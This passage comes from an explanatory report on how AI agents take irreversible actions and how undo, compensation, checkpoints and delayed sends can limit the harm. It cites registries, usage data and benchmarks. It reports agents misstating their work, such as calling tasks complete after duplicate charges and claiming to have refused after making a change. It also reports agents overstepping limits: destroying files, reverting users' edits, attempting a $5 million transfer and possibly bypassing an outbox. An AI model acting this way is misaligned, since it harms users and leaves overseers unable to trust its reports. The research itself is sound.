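By these definitions, the gym cancellation would be at least R3, because only the staff could put the member back. It would be R4 if the member had missed a place in the class as a result.

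The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to outside software. A server here is a set of tools for one service or purpose. Waghmare and Sufi put 333 tools, which only read or search, in R0. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the irreversible class. Irreversible tools therefore make up 21.5% of the registry and 56.7% of the tools that change something.

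The second figure is more relevant to someone deciding what to let an agent change. Both figures probably overstate how often actions are irreversible in ordinary use, because Waghmare and Sufi label each tool by the broadest effect it can have. A tool that can run any database command gets R4 even if an agent uses it to correct one phone number, which a developer can reverse if they saved the old number first. Waghmare and Sufi also chose the tools deliberately instead of sampling at random, and many are for programmers, such as those for managing code and databases. The percentages therefore can't show how much consumer software is irreversible.

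MCP already lets developers label a tool with hints, such as whether it only reads, whether it may destroy something and whether it deals with outside systems. Under the standard, these hints count as unreliable unless they come from a trusted source. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their five classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reached outside systems became R4. Among the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1.

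This comparison was possible for 481 tools, and the hints disagreed with the registry for 118 of them (24.5%). Read-only tools raise the overall match rate because they are common and easy to classify. Of the 178 compared tools that the registry lists as changing something, the hints gave the same class for only 83 (47%).

In 85 of the 118 disagreements the hints were stricter than the registry, and in 33 they were more lenient. Most of the strictness comes from the translation, which put the tool in R4 in 81 of the 85 cases, either because it could change outside systems or because its developer had left the hint blank and the standard assumes the worst. The hints also cannot express compensation, so they were bound to differ from the registry on every R2 tool. A shop's refund operation and a public announcement could receive the same hints, although only the refund operation has a known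 remedy.

The lenient cases matter more for safety. For 20 tools, the hints would have let an agent act without approval where the registry required it. The hints marked ten of these as read-only, although the registry listed them as irreversible. For another 41 tools, the hints would have made an agent ask the user for approval that the registry did not require.

None of this establishes which labels are right. The registry is a draft that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher, meaning harder to reverse, and six were lower. As a coauthor who could see the AI's suggestions, Sufi wasn't an independent judge.

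Of the 34 reviewed tools labeled irreversible in the draft, 30 kept that label, compared with just one of the 31 labeled restorable. The "restorable" label, which would let an agent act first and tell the user later, therefore looks particularly unreliable. If Sufi's ratings held for the rest of the registry in the same proportions, about 31% of the tools would be irreversible instead of 21.5%. Given how the review worked, 31% isn't a better estimate, but the difference shows how much the result depends on judgments such as whether an outsider may have noticed a change.

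### How often agents take irreversible actions

The number is far smaller in Anthropic's usage data. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' software made through its API in late 2025 and early 2026, and had Claude classify each one from its context. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Anthropic gave the example of sending an email to a customer.

The two figures are compatible because Waghmare and Sufi counted each available tool once, while Anthropic counted the calls that agents made. An agent may have many irreversible tools and seldom call them, as the problem with the lower bound in *Revisable by Design* showed.

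Anthropic's figure also includes calls that only read or searched, so it should be compared with the registry's 21.5%, not the 56.7%. Anthropic did not report what share of calls changed something. If one in ten did, 8% of those changes would have been irreversible.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A coding agent may edit the same files hundreds of times, usually with a version history from which earlier versions can be restored. Anthropic notes that its sampling method gives extra weight to such long tasks.

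Consumer errands probably involve a higher share of consequential changes. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 200 recorded runs in which an agent handled requests for a simulated airline. Their system would have paused for approval at 332 of the 1,678 calls, or about one in five. Some of those calls have a known remedy, so the irreversible share would be lower. Even so, the 0.8% figure may not apply to someone using an agent to manage travel.

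Claude's classifications may be wrong in either direction. Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons, and could not always tell real actions from tests, where a "sent" email might go nowhere. An email to a customer is easy to recognise as irreversible, but a cancelled booking may look reversible because the tool call doesn't show whether somebody else is waiting for the place.

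Even a small rate adds up over a long task. If each call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, it has a 99.2% chance of not being so. If the calls are also independent, meaning that one tells you nothing about the next, the chance that a run of *n* calls includes at least one irreversible action is:

1 − 0.992ⁿ

The chance of taking at least one irreversible action is about 8% over 10 calls, about 55% over 100 calls, and 98% over 500 calls. The chance of making an irreversible mistake should be lower, because users presumably wanted most of those emails sent.

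Irreversible calls probably don't occur independently, because they are likely to cluster in certain tasks. An agent that can only edit private files with a version history may never take an irreversible action, however long it runs, while an agent that sends newsletters does so with almost every message. Calls within a run also affect each other, since an agent that has just sent one invitation is likely to send another.

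The share of runs that contain an irreversible call can depend heavily on how those calls are distributed. Suppose 1,000 runs make 100 calls each, and 800 of the 100,000 calls (0.8%) are irreversible. If the calls were independent, about 550 runs (55%) would contain at least one irreversible call. If all 800 came from 20 runs that sent 40 emails each, only those 20 runs (2%) would. The share could be as low as 0.8%, if eight runs made only irreversible calls, or as high as 80%, if 800 runs made one each.

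Anthropic's published data can't narrow that range. The company can't reliably tell which API calls belong to the same run. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but people use that product overwhelmingly for programming, where an agent has less reason to email a customer or give up somebody's place in a queue.

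## Controlled experiments: whether agents recover and whether undo works

Usage data can show how often agents take actions that look irreversible, but not whether anyone could have corrected their effects. To find out, researchers build simulated banks, phone companies and other services and watch what agents do when something goes wrong. They can repeat the same failure thousands of times and check every record afterwards.

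### A payment that may have gone through

*UndoBench* (October 2026) tests what happens when a change goes through but its confirmation gets lost. Suppose an agent renews a $1,200 subscription. The payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived. If it sends the request again, the service charges another $1,200. If it doesn't retry and the first request never arrived, the subscription lapses.

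The main study used 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription, wiring money and paging an engineer. Agents did each task in pairs of runs from the same starting point, one normal and one with the fault. Of the 2,880 normal runs, 2,406 (83.5%) succeeded. *UndoBench* measures conditional recovery, which counts only those 2,406 pairs:

pairs in which both runs succeeded ÷ pairs in which the normal run succeeded = 1,124 ÷ 2,406 = 46.7%

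The study counted a faulted run as a success only if the agent finished the task with nothing missing or duplicated. It compared three methods, each in 960 pairs.

| Method after an error | Conditional recovery | Trials with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Resend the request, up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Resend with idempotency keys | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Consult a local log of changes, then usually resend | 43.9% | 51.7% |

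The local log helped little because it recorded what the agent had sent, not whether the service had acted on it.

Idempotency keys should prevent a duplicate charge when an agent resends a request, provided the server supports them. The agent labels its request "renewal-99", for example, and uses the same label when it resends. If the server supports keys, it recognizes the repeated label, returns the result of the first charge and leaves the balance at $1,800. Otherwise, it ignores the label and charges another $1,200.

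Agents attached keys to every change, but the servers recognised them in only three of the 12 workflows. In those three, agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. Three more workflows were safe for other reasons, such as a database rejecting a repeat of the same change to its structure. In five of the remaining six, resending caused a duplicate in every trial, with or without keys. The gain of about 11 percentage points in the table therefore averages workflows where keys gave complete protection with workflows where they gave none. With so few workflows, the gain was not statistically clear.

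These agents ran on two small open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). The researchers found the same gap when they extended the experiment to newer commercial models. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 80.7% of normal runs, but with simple resending its conditional recovery was only 21.1%, and duplicates occurred in 65.6% of those trials. The same figures for GLM-5.2 were 77.7%, 21.9% and 51.3%. When the researchers made every server recognise keys, the two models' combined conditional recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and the duplicates disappeared.

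Recovery also depended on when the connection failed. If it failed before the change, resending was safe, and the newer models recovered in 78.4% of the tasks they could otherwise do. If it failed partway through a change with several steps, which could be tested in only four workflows, resending never worked, even with keys. Checking the service first raised recovery to 25.9%, but all of those recoveries came from one workflow, where the check showed that half the job was already done.

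Checking first also did well after a lost confirmation, but this result is less reassuring. In seven of the 12 workflows, the program had no way to check, so it didn't resend. That was always right in this test because every change had gone through. If a customer's payment had actually been lost, the program would have needed to send it again.

### When the model decides whether to retry

In the main *UndoBench* comparison, a fixed rule controlled resending, so the duplicates are better evidence about the rule than about the models' judgment. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) let the models choose whether to resend. The study covered nine models and 25,930 runs in simulated services for posting, billing, email and similar jobs. The agents were instructed to do everything exactly once, and they could look up existing records, wait, or ask a simulated human operator.

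The table gives results for the six stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the server reported a fault | Error message | 8% |
| It took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| It took effect twice | Success | 74% |

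The first row describes the situation in the main *UndoBench* study, where capable models nearly always looked for the charge before trying again. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which appears in both studies, caused duplicates in 65.6% of trials under the fixed rule. When it could choose, it caused them in an average of 14% of trials across three kinds of fault that a check could resolve. The settings differ in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. But developers should be wary of adding automatic retries to a model that would have checked. When Li added them, the share of runs completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%.

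Checking fails when the request is still on its way. The agent looks for the charge after 20 seconds, finds nothing and sends another request, and then the original takes effect at 90 seconds. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose listings showed new entries only after a delay. They counted that delay from the error, but they should have counted it from when the request took effect, which was later and unknown to them.

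Li proved that no amount of checking can guarantee a correct result if there is no known limit on how long a request may take. To be sure of finishing the task even if the first request is lost, an agent must resend it at some point, but the original could always arrive after that. A key solves this because the server treats both requests as one. In tests with four of the models, letting every service accept keys reduced duplicates from 28% of runs to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of the faulted runs.

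The stronger models duplicated more actions when they could check reliable, up-to-date records (28%) than when they had no records to check (13%). Without records, they usually asked the human operator. With records, they relied on a search that could not show requests still in progress. The simulated operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 minutes, which most customer service departments could not promise.

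In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete. A user who is told this has no reason to check for a second charge while it is still easy to cancel.

### Repairing a completed mistake

Recovering from a lost confirmation is different from recovering from a mistaken action that went through, such as deleting the wrong database. In the second case, no error message alerts the agent, so it has to notice for itself that the request was wrong.

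In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested whether agents recover from mistakes. They used 129 mistakes that ten open models had made during simulated tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored the records to the moment just after each mistake and had other agents continue from there, which produced 5,760 attempts by 12 models.

Some agents received no help. A second group learned only that an earlier action had been a mistake, and a third learned exactly which action it was. A fourth group also received guidance on repairing the mistake. A complete recovery meant correcting the mistake, finishing the task and leaving protected data intact. If there was a simulated user, the agent also had to tell the user about the mistake.

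The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, succeeded in 16% of its attempts without help and 27% with repair guidance. Across all 12 models, the success rates were 2% and 5%. Pointing out the mistaken action made almost no difference for most models, so failing to find the mistake can't be the only reason they fail.

These rates include mistakes that nobody could have repaired. Before running the agents, Dokme and colleagues looked for a sequence of permitted actions that would correct each mistake. They found a working fix for 57 mistakes, proved that 15 had none, and could not determine whether the other 57 had one. GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely from the fixable mistakes it faced in 32% of attempts without help and 54% with guidance. Deleted records were especially difficult for the open models, which restored them in only 2 of 60 guided attempts even though a fix existed each time.

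The study also traced how long repair remained possible in 30 of the original runs. In nine, the researchers could identify the exact step at which repair became impossible, and each time it was the mistaken action itself. In another 14, the agent could still have repaired the mistake at the end of the run.

Agents often finished the task without correcting the mistake. In one set of tasks, 84 attempts passed the original test of success, but 40 of them left the mistake in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Agents given guidance corrected the mistake at some point in 168 attempts, but later undid their own correction in 18 of them.

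In the customer service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the mistake in 74% of attempts without repair guidance, while no other model did so in more than 6%. How often a model tells the user may matter more in practice than how often it repairs the mistake, since a user who knows about a wrong booking can at least phone the company.

The results probably understate what the best current agents can do. GPT-6.1-sol ran with low reasoning effort, and most attempts began from a history that another model had written. An agent may be better or worse at questioning its own recent decisions than another model's. The mistakes were selected for testing, so the 15 unfixable ones don't show what share of agents' errors are irreversible.

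### Stopping before the action

Some mistakes cannot be undone, so it matters whether an agent stops before making them. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one task the agent should carry out and an almost identical one that contains a reason to refuse or ask a question, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other.

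An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random guessing averages at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%.

On average, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out, but held back from 59.1% of those they should not. With the latter, they were no more careful when the task would change something, such as cancelling a flight, than when it asked only for information, such as a report about flights. They held back from 58.5% of the first kind and 61.8% of the second, and the difference was not statistically clear.

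In most failures, the agent either went ahead or did nothing without explaining why. In 115 runs (2.6%), it made a change and then told the user that it had refused or needed clarification. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would leave the user without a flight.

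The 2.6% figure includes tasks that asked only for information. In tasks that called for a change, the rate was about 4%, with GPT-5.1 at 10.1% and GPT-5.2 at 8.6%. These cases are a small share of failures, but they are particularly bad for anyone hoping to undo the action, because someone who reads that the agent has held off will probably not check the booking until the free cancellation period has passed.

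In tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the agents' failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information, so more lookups before acting would not have prevented those failures. Three models also tried to transfer $5 million and were stopped only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

Liu and colleagues describe the changes in post-hoc abstention as irreversible, but their automatic check detects any change, reversible or not. Cancelling the last seat on a flight is harder to reverse than creating a file, which the agent could delete. Language models also wrote the tasks and judged the agents' replies. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and each rated at least 94 well designed, so poor tasks are unlikely to explain the low scores.

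Newer models may do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and workplace tests. OpenAI was testing its own product on different tasks, so the size of any improvement on these pairs is unknown.

### What an undo brings back, and what it erases

An agent that notices its mistake can reverse it only if the undo procedure works. Waghmare and Sufi tested several such procedures on files, databases and web forms made for the purpose. They ran the procedures directly, without a language model, and compared the results with the original state.

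The file tests compared three ways of reversing an agent's edit: restoring the whole saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since, and performing a three-way merge. The merge compares the saved copy, the file as the agent left it and the current file, then tries to remove only the agent's change. Each combination gave the same result on all four test files.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
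|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Original returns, later edit erased | Nothing restored, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Original returns, later edit erased | Nothing restored, later edit kept | Nothing restored, later edit kept |

Suppose an agent wrongly changes the time of a dinner in a shared plan from 6 p.m. to 8 p.m., and a guest then adds a paragraph about a nut allergy. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's change corrects the time but deletes the allergy warning, while a merge corrects the time and keeps the warning.

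If the host has meanwhile changed 8 p.m. to 7 p.m., no automatic merge is safe. The host may want dinner at 7 regardless of what the agent did, or may have moved it an hour earlier because 8 seemed too late. In the tests, the merge left the line unchanged, which keeps the host's choice but requires a person to decide the right time.

The same problem arose in Git, a program that records versions of files. The documented way to undo the last version the agent recorded was to step back by one. If a colleague had recorded another version in the meantime, this removed the colleague's version from the current history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file stayed on disk, so the work was not lost. A simple check that the latest version was still the agent's prevented the mistake.

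A restoration in Git can also look complete when it isn't. In one test, the agent recorded a version while the project was partway through merging two lines of work. Going back to that version restored the files but not the markers Git uses to track an unfinished merge, so comparing only the files would not have revealed the problem.

The clearest example came from SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, and another writer added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to exactly its original state, but also destroyed the new row. A test that checked only whether the original state had returned would have counted this undo as a complete success.

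A more careful procedure worked for changes to individual values. If an agent raised a price from $40 to $45, the program would set it back to $40 only if it was still $45. In the tests, this preserved later changes to other rows and left the value alone if someone had changed it again. The procedure can't detect that a colleague saw the $45 price and quoted it to a customer, because reading a value doesn't change it.

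An undo has to remove the mistake and preserve later writes, which are separate tests. Suppose an agent mistakenly removes A from a waiting list of A, B, C and D, and then E joins. Restoring the list saved before the removal puts A back in first place but deletes E. Putting A at the front of the current list restores A's place and keeps E.

Agents can also destroy later writes without attempting an undo. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for not reverting them. It also added instructions telling the model to ask the real user about conflicts. This should help, but a model that has learned to leave other people's edits alone may still run a restoration command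 that overwrites them.

In the browser tests, recovering a draft could depend on how the tab was reopened. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into five versions of a web form, closed the tab, and then tried both the browser's restore function and opening the same address afresh. Opening the address afresh produced an empty form in all three browsers unless the page had saved the draft in the browser's longer-term storage. An agent that closed a tab by mistake and went back to the address could therefore conclude that the text was gone, when the restore function in Chromium or Firefox might have recovered it.

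Pages that saved every keystroke in that storage recovered the full draft by both routes in all three browsers. When a page had saved only the first edit, Safari restored that older draft by either route. An old draft could be worse than an empty form, since an agent might submit it without noticing that the rest of the text was missing.

These small, deliberately chosen tests can disprove a general promise that actions can be undone, but they can't show how often undo fails in ordinary software. The later edits in the tests always came before the repair began, but on a busy booking site, another customer could act after a program checks the record and before it restores it.

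### The people missing from the simulations

The percentages in these studies describe results under experimental conditions, not how often accidents happen in ordinary use. *UndoBench* found duplicates in 53.3% of trials with simple resending because the researchers had broken the connection in every trial. Estimating how many real customers pay twice would also require knowing how often confirmations get lost and which services accept keys.

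More importantly, no real people lost anything in these tests. The users in the customer service tasks were language models, and the emails had no human readers. Li came closest to measuring the harm that remains after a repair, by counting a double charge as a failure even if the agent later refunded it. But that measure doesn't distinguish a customer who never noticed the charge from one who missed a rent payment because the money was gone for three days.

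The experiments also leave out the competition for places that made the gym case harmful. No other customer took a released place while the agent was trying to restore it. Researchers could include this competition by simulating a gym class with a dozen members who join, leave and accept places on their own schedules. They could run the simulation with and without the agent's mistake, repair the list after the mistake, and compare where each member ended up. This would measure lost places directly, but not how much a place mattered to the person who lost it or whether a real gym's staff would agree to give it back.

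## Systems built for reversal, and how well they performed

In the *SecondChance* tests, agents seldom repaired a mistake even when researchers told them which action was wrong. Some engineers have therefore put the means of reversal in separate software, which records what an agent does and can restore or compensate for it later. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly gives a good reason for this, which is that the misunderstanding behind a mistake can also spoil the repair. In July 2025 a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and its move commands destroyed the files one after another. When the user asked for them back, the agent looked in a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly suggests relying on journals, versioned data and read-only backups outside the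 agent.

### An email server that could rewind

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) presents an undo system built for people who run email servers. Studies at the time attributed roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operators' mistakes.

Suppose an administrator sets up a spam filter on Monday, and it discards genuine mail until someone notices on Wednesday. Restoring Monday's backup would remove the bad filter but lose two days of everybody's mail. Brown and Patterson's system works in three stages instead:

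1. It rewinds the whole server, including the operating system, to a point before the mistake.
2. The administrator repairs the filter, or changes anything else that needs changing.
3. The system replays the deliveries and user actions that came after that point, this time on the repaired server.

Replay depends on a proxy, a program between the users and the server that records users' requests rather than the server's actions. If a user deletes a message, the proxy logs the request, and the replay deletes the message again. Mail that the bad filter threw away goes through the corrected filter and reaches the user.

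The administrator can also edit the log before replaying it. A gym with such a system could rewind its waiting list, delete the agent's cancellation from the log and replay everything else. The stranger would be back in first place, and anyone who had joined since would still be on the list.

Reversal is harder when people have already seen the results. The repaired filter may remove a message on Wednesday that someone read on Tuesday. Brown and Patterson welcomed changes to mail that nobody had opened, since those were the purpose of the repair. When a change affected mail that someone had seen, the system had to detect the inconsistency and compensate, for example by explaining the change to the reader. An explanation spares the reader some confusion, but it doesn't undo a reply they have already sent.

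The prototype slowed the server only slightly and could keep days or weeks of history on one disk. But Brown and Patterson's method requires control of the whole server and a proxy that every request passes through, and an agent booking a class through a gym's website has neither.

### Undo for language-model agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed *GoEX*, an early runtime with undo for language models. A runtime is the software that carries out a model's tool calls. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check a command or code beforehand, so the user should let the agent act, look at the outcome and undo it if it is wrong.

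If the runtime controls a database or a set of files, it can save versions and return to an earlier one. It has no such control over Gmail, so Patil and colleagues suggest copying an email to the user's computer before deleting it. Saving a version after every action would take a lot of storage, so they propose grouping actions and saving between groups.

*GoEX* limits in advance the possible damage from actions that nobody can undo. For example, a user could let an agent read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues point out that someone might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want an agent to access their bank account.

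Checking an AI agent's actions afterwards is safe only to the extent that those actions can be undone. For example, a message sent in Slack, a workplace chat service, can be deleted, but colleagues may have already read it.

Undo is uncommon in research on agents. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) sorted 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that only 27 (6%) offered any kind of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 cover correcting a fact in an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, which Ding and colleagues say is rarer still. They describe their collection as a map of the field and not a census, so the 6% doesn't estimate how many products have undo.

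### Compensation from a log

Several newer systems record an agent's actions and undo them in reverse order. STRATUS, by Chen and colleagues (2026), does this for agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. According to *POLAR*, it divides a repair into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses the latest one first. STRATUS keeps or reverses a transaction depending on a score for the severity of the fault. This design suits a company repairing its own servers, because the undo agent probably has the permissions it needs. But STRATUS could keep a harmful change if the score doesn't measure that kind of harm.

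In *SagaLLM* (2025), Chang and Geng applied the saga, which pairs each step with a compensation, to tasks that a language model plans. The model writes a plan, a person can check it, and a model then turns it into code for the steps and their compensations. *SagaLLM* also filters what the agents keep in working memory so that details needed for a reversal, such as a booking number, don't get lost in a long task.

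*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, from May 2026, lets an agent decide its steps as it goes, for example when booking a flight, a hotel and a car, and adds a recovery program underneath.

1. Before the agent's request to book the flight goes out, the recovery program writes it to a log as pending. If the program crashed at that moment, the log would still show that a booking might exist.
2. The airline confirms booking F21. The program marks the entry as completed and stores the number.
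3. The same thing happens with the hotel, which confirms booking H88.
4. The car company returns an error. If the error looks temporary, the program tries again, waiting between attempts.
5. If that fails, a language model looks for another tool that could do the same job, such as one for a different car company.
6. If there is none, the program rebuilds the order of events from the log and reverses it. It cancels H88 first and then F21.
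7. It adds a summary to the agent's conversation, so the agent knows that it no longer has a flight or a hotel.

To cancel H88, the program must identify the tool that reverses a hotel booking and locate the booking number. A developer can specify this when setting up the agent, or the booking tool's maker can add a label naming the tool that reverses it, which *RAC* proposes as an addition to the Model Context Protocol. If neither has done so, the program relies on a language model's guess.

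The tests used simulated customer service and planning tasks. Most of the planning tasks listed the possible failures in their instructions, and an agent without a recovery program handled those as reliably as *RAC*. The two differed on three extra tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Unexpected failure | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | *SagaLLM* | *RAC* |
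|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine stops temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine stops for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flight task is closest to a real errand, because the agent had to cancel two successful bookings when the third could not be made. *RAC* did best, but when the researchers repeated the task with a more capable model, GPT-5.4, all four methods failed every time. They attributed that model's worse results to hallucination. Three runs are too few to say much about reliability, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that a fixed recovery procedure protects users from the model's errors. A language model still chose the compensating actions in these runs.

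*SagaLLM* did worse when events departed from its plan, because it planned again from the start. In one run without a limit on cost, it went through ten rounds of planning and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. On real services, each could have been a cancellation request. But the comparison may be unfair to *SagaLLM*. Its published code didn't run properly, its creators didn't reply to the *RAC* team, and the team tested its own repaired version.

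One serious gap in *RAC* is that it assumes a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensation for that tool. The rule is practical, since a program that stopped whenever it couldn't "unprint" a line of text would be useless. But it also applies to an email that nobody can recall, so the rollback could finish without an error while the recipient still had the message.

In the published algorithm, a failed compensation ends the rollback and produces an error report for the user. Because the program undoes actions in reverse order, if the hotel refused to cancel H88, the flight would stay booked too, even though the airline might have cancelled it. It would be safer to attempt every compensation that doesn't depend on the failed one and then tell the user exactly which bookings remain.

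Trying again is risky because, as *UndoBench* demonstrated, an action that appears to have failed may have succeeded, with only its confirmation lost. A log helps only if something starts the rollback. *RAC* can use developer-written checks to look for mistakes that produce no error message, but a developer is unlikely to foresee that an agent will book the wrong weekend.

### Returning to a checkpoint

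A system can return the whole workspace to an earlier state instead of reversing actions one at a time. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for agents working on software. Before each of the model's decisions, the system saves the conversation so far and the state of the files together as a checkpoint. If the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores the files and the conversation, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

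In one test, an agent had to repair a program for reading astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, leaving six deliberately faulty ones unchanged. It ran the cataloguing tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent that could only continue from that point made new faulty files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that could only start over recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs, and it never completed the task in 26 restarts. With *AgentRewind*, the agent went back to just before it ran the tool, kept its repairs and used the right setting.

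Across 82 engineering tasks, the system raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Zhuang and colleagues also tested versions with one part missing.

| What the agent got back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, it could only carry on | 62.2% |
| Files, conversation and note | 87.8% |
| Files and note, with the conversation left as it was | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation, without a note | 51.2% |
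| Conversation and note, with the files left as they were | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files was much worse than having no rewind. The conversation went back to a point before the agent's changes, but the files still contained them.

*AgentRewind* rewinds an agent's conversation but restores only the files in its workspace, so any effects on outside services remain. Suppose the system saves a checkpoint at 10:00, the agent pays a restaurant an $80 deposit at 10:05, and at 10:10 it gets stuck and rewinds. Its conversation now ends before the payment, but the restaurant still has the $80. Unless the agent's note mentions the deposit, the agent may well pay again. A payment made before the checkpoint would not be repeated, because the system restores earlier steps from its records without running them again.

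A permanent record of an agent's outside effects, stored where a restore can't change it, would reduce this risk. Waghmare and Sufi describe ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what an agent may retry after a restore. Such a record can prevent a duplicate payment, but it doesn't refund the original one.

The gain of 25.6 points is probably more than users should expect elsewhere. Zhuang and colleagues built the 82 tasks themselves, and many involve operations that the usual tools can't reverse, which is where a checkpoint helps most. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. On the 82 tasks, the agent also received a report from a checking program after every attempt, identifying the first requirement it had failed. An agent sent to book a table has no such program, so it may never find out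 that it should rewind.

### Showing users what they cannot reverse

*Task-State Governance*, published in October 2026, describes TaskVM, which leaves more of these decisions to the user. TaskVM displays what the user wants to change, what must stay as it is, and what is currently on the screen, all beside the running applications. If a meeting is postponed, the user might ask for a new calendar entry and announcement but mark a flight booking as protected.

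TaskVM labels every action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM previews the steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically. It then unticks boxes, clears forms or sends cancellation notes through the same screens a person would use. If the user changes the goal while the agent is choosing its next step, TaskVM discards the outdated step, but it can't recall a step it has already sent.

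A separate check looks at fresh screenshots before TaskVM reports a task as complete. This guards against an agent that reports success too early, but in the tests GPT-5.6-sol both performed the tasks and checked them, so it could make the same mistake twice.

TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 simulated tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for two ordinary agents, but took more than twice as long as either. When a task required restoring an earlier state, TaskVM succeeded in 4 of 6 trials. The ordinary agents failed all 8 of their trials because they had no restore function. In a separate set of 18 harder tests, TaskVM failed only once, when an unresolved timing fault blocked a rollback.

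The researchers also asked 37 people to supervise recorded agent runs, using both TaskVM and an ordinary chat window. On a scale of 1 to 7, people rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, and two used it with chat.

Yet people's own attempts to correct the agent succeeded equally often with both, in 18 of 35 scored cases. The recordings kept the agent's behaviour identical, so the study couldn't show whether TaskVM would prevent more harm in real use. It does show that an interface with an undo button can raise people's trust without making their corrections more successful, which is worrying if that trust leads them to watch the agent less closely.

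Some evidence, however, suggests that TaskVM makes people less overconfident. When asked what the agent had changed, people were about 70% confident with either interface, but they answered every question correctly 57% of the time with TaskVM and 45% with chat. These figures come from only about 20 responses for each interface, too few to settle the matter.

The preview also depends on accurate labels. If a label wrongly marks a cancelled reservation as reversible, the user will be reassured that they can get it back, even though the restaurant has no duty to restore it.

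### Delays, holds and rehearsals

Many actions with no inverse become reversible if the software delays their effect. Email is the easiest case. A developer can give the agent a "send" tool that only places the message in an outbox, and have a separate program send it later unless the user objects. This avoids relying on the agent to save a draft and wait. The agent shouldn't have access to the real send operation, or it may bypass the outbox. The tool should also report the message as "queued", not "sent", so the agent doesn't tell the user it has arrived.

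The right delay depends on the message. A newsletter can wait an hour, but a message saying that someone is running ten minutes late has to go immediately. Saving a message as a draft gives users as long as they need to review it, but they have to send it themselves. A timed outbox sends every message the user doesn't stop, including those they never looked at.

With soft deletion, the software hides a deleted item for a fixed period before destroying it, much as an outbox holds a message before sending it. Railway, for example, now allows 48 hours. This protection fails if the agent also has permission to delete hidden items permanently.

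A booking service can offer a temporary hold. Suppose a theatre has five seats left and an agent asks for one at 3:00 p.m. The theatre sets the seat aside until 3:15 and shows four seats to everyone else. If the user confirms in time, the hold becomes a sale. Otherwise it lapses, and nobody has to process a refund. One important advantage over compensation is that the reversal happens by default if the agent crashes or the user forgets to confirm.

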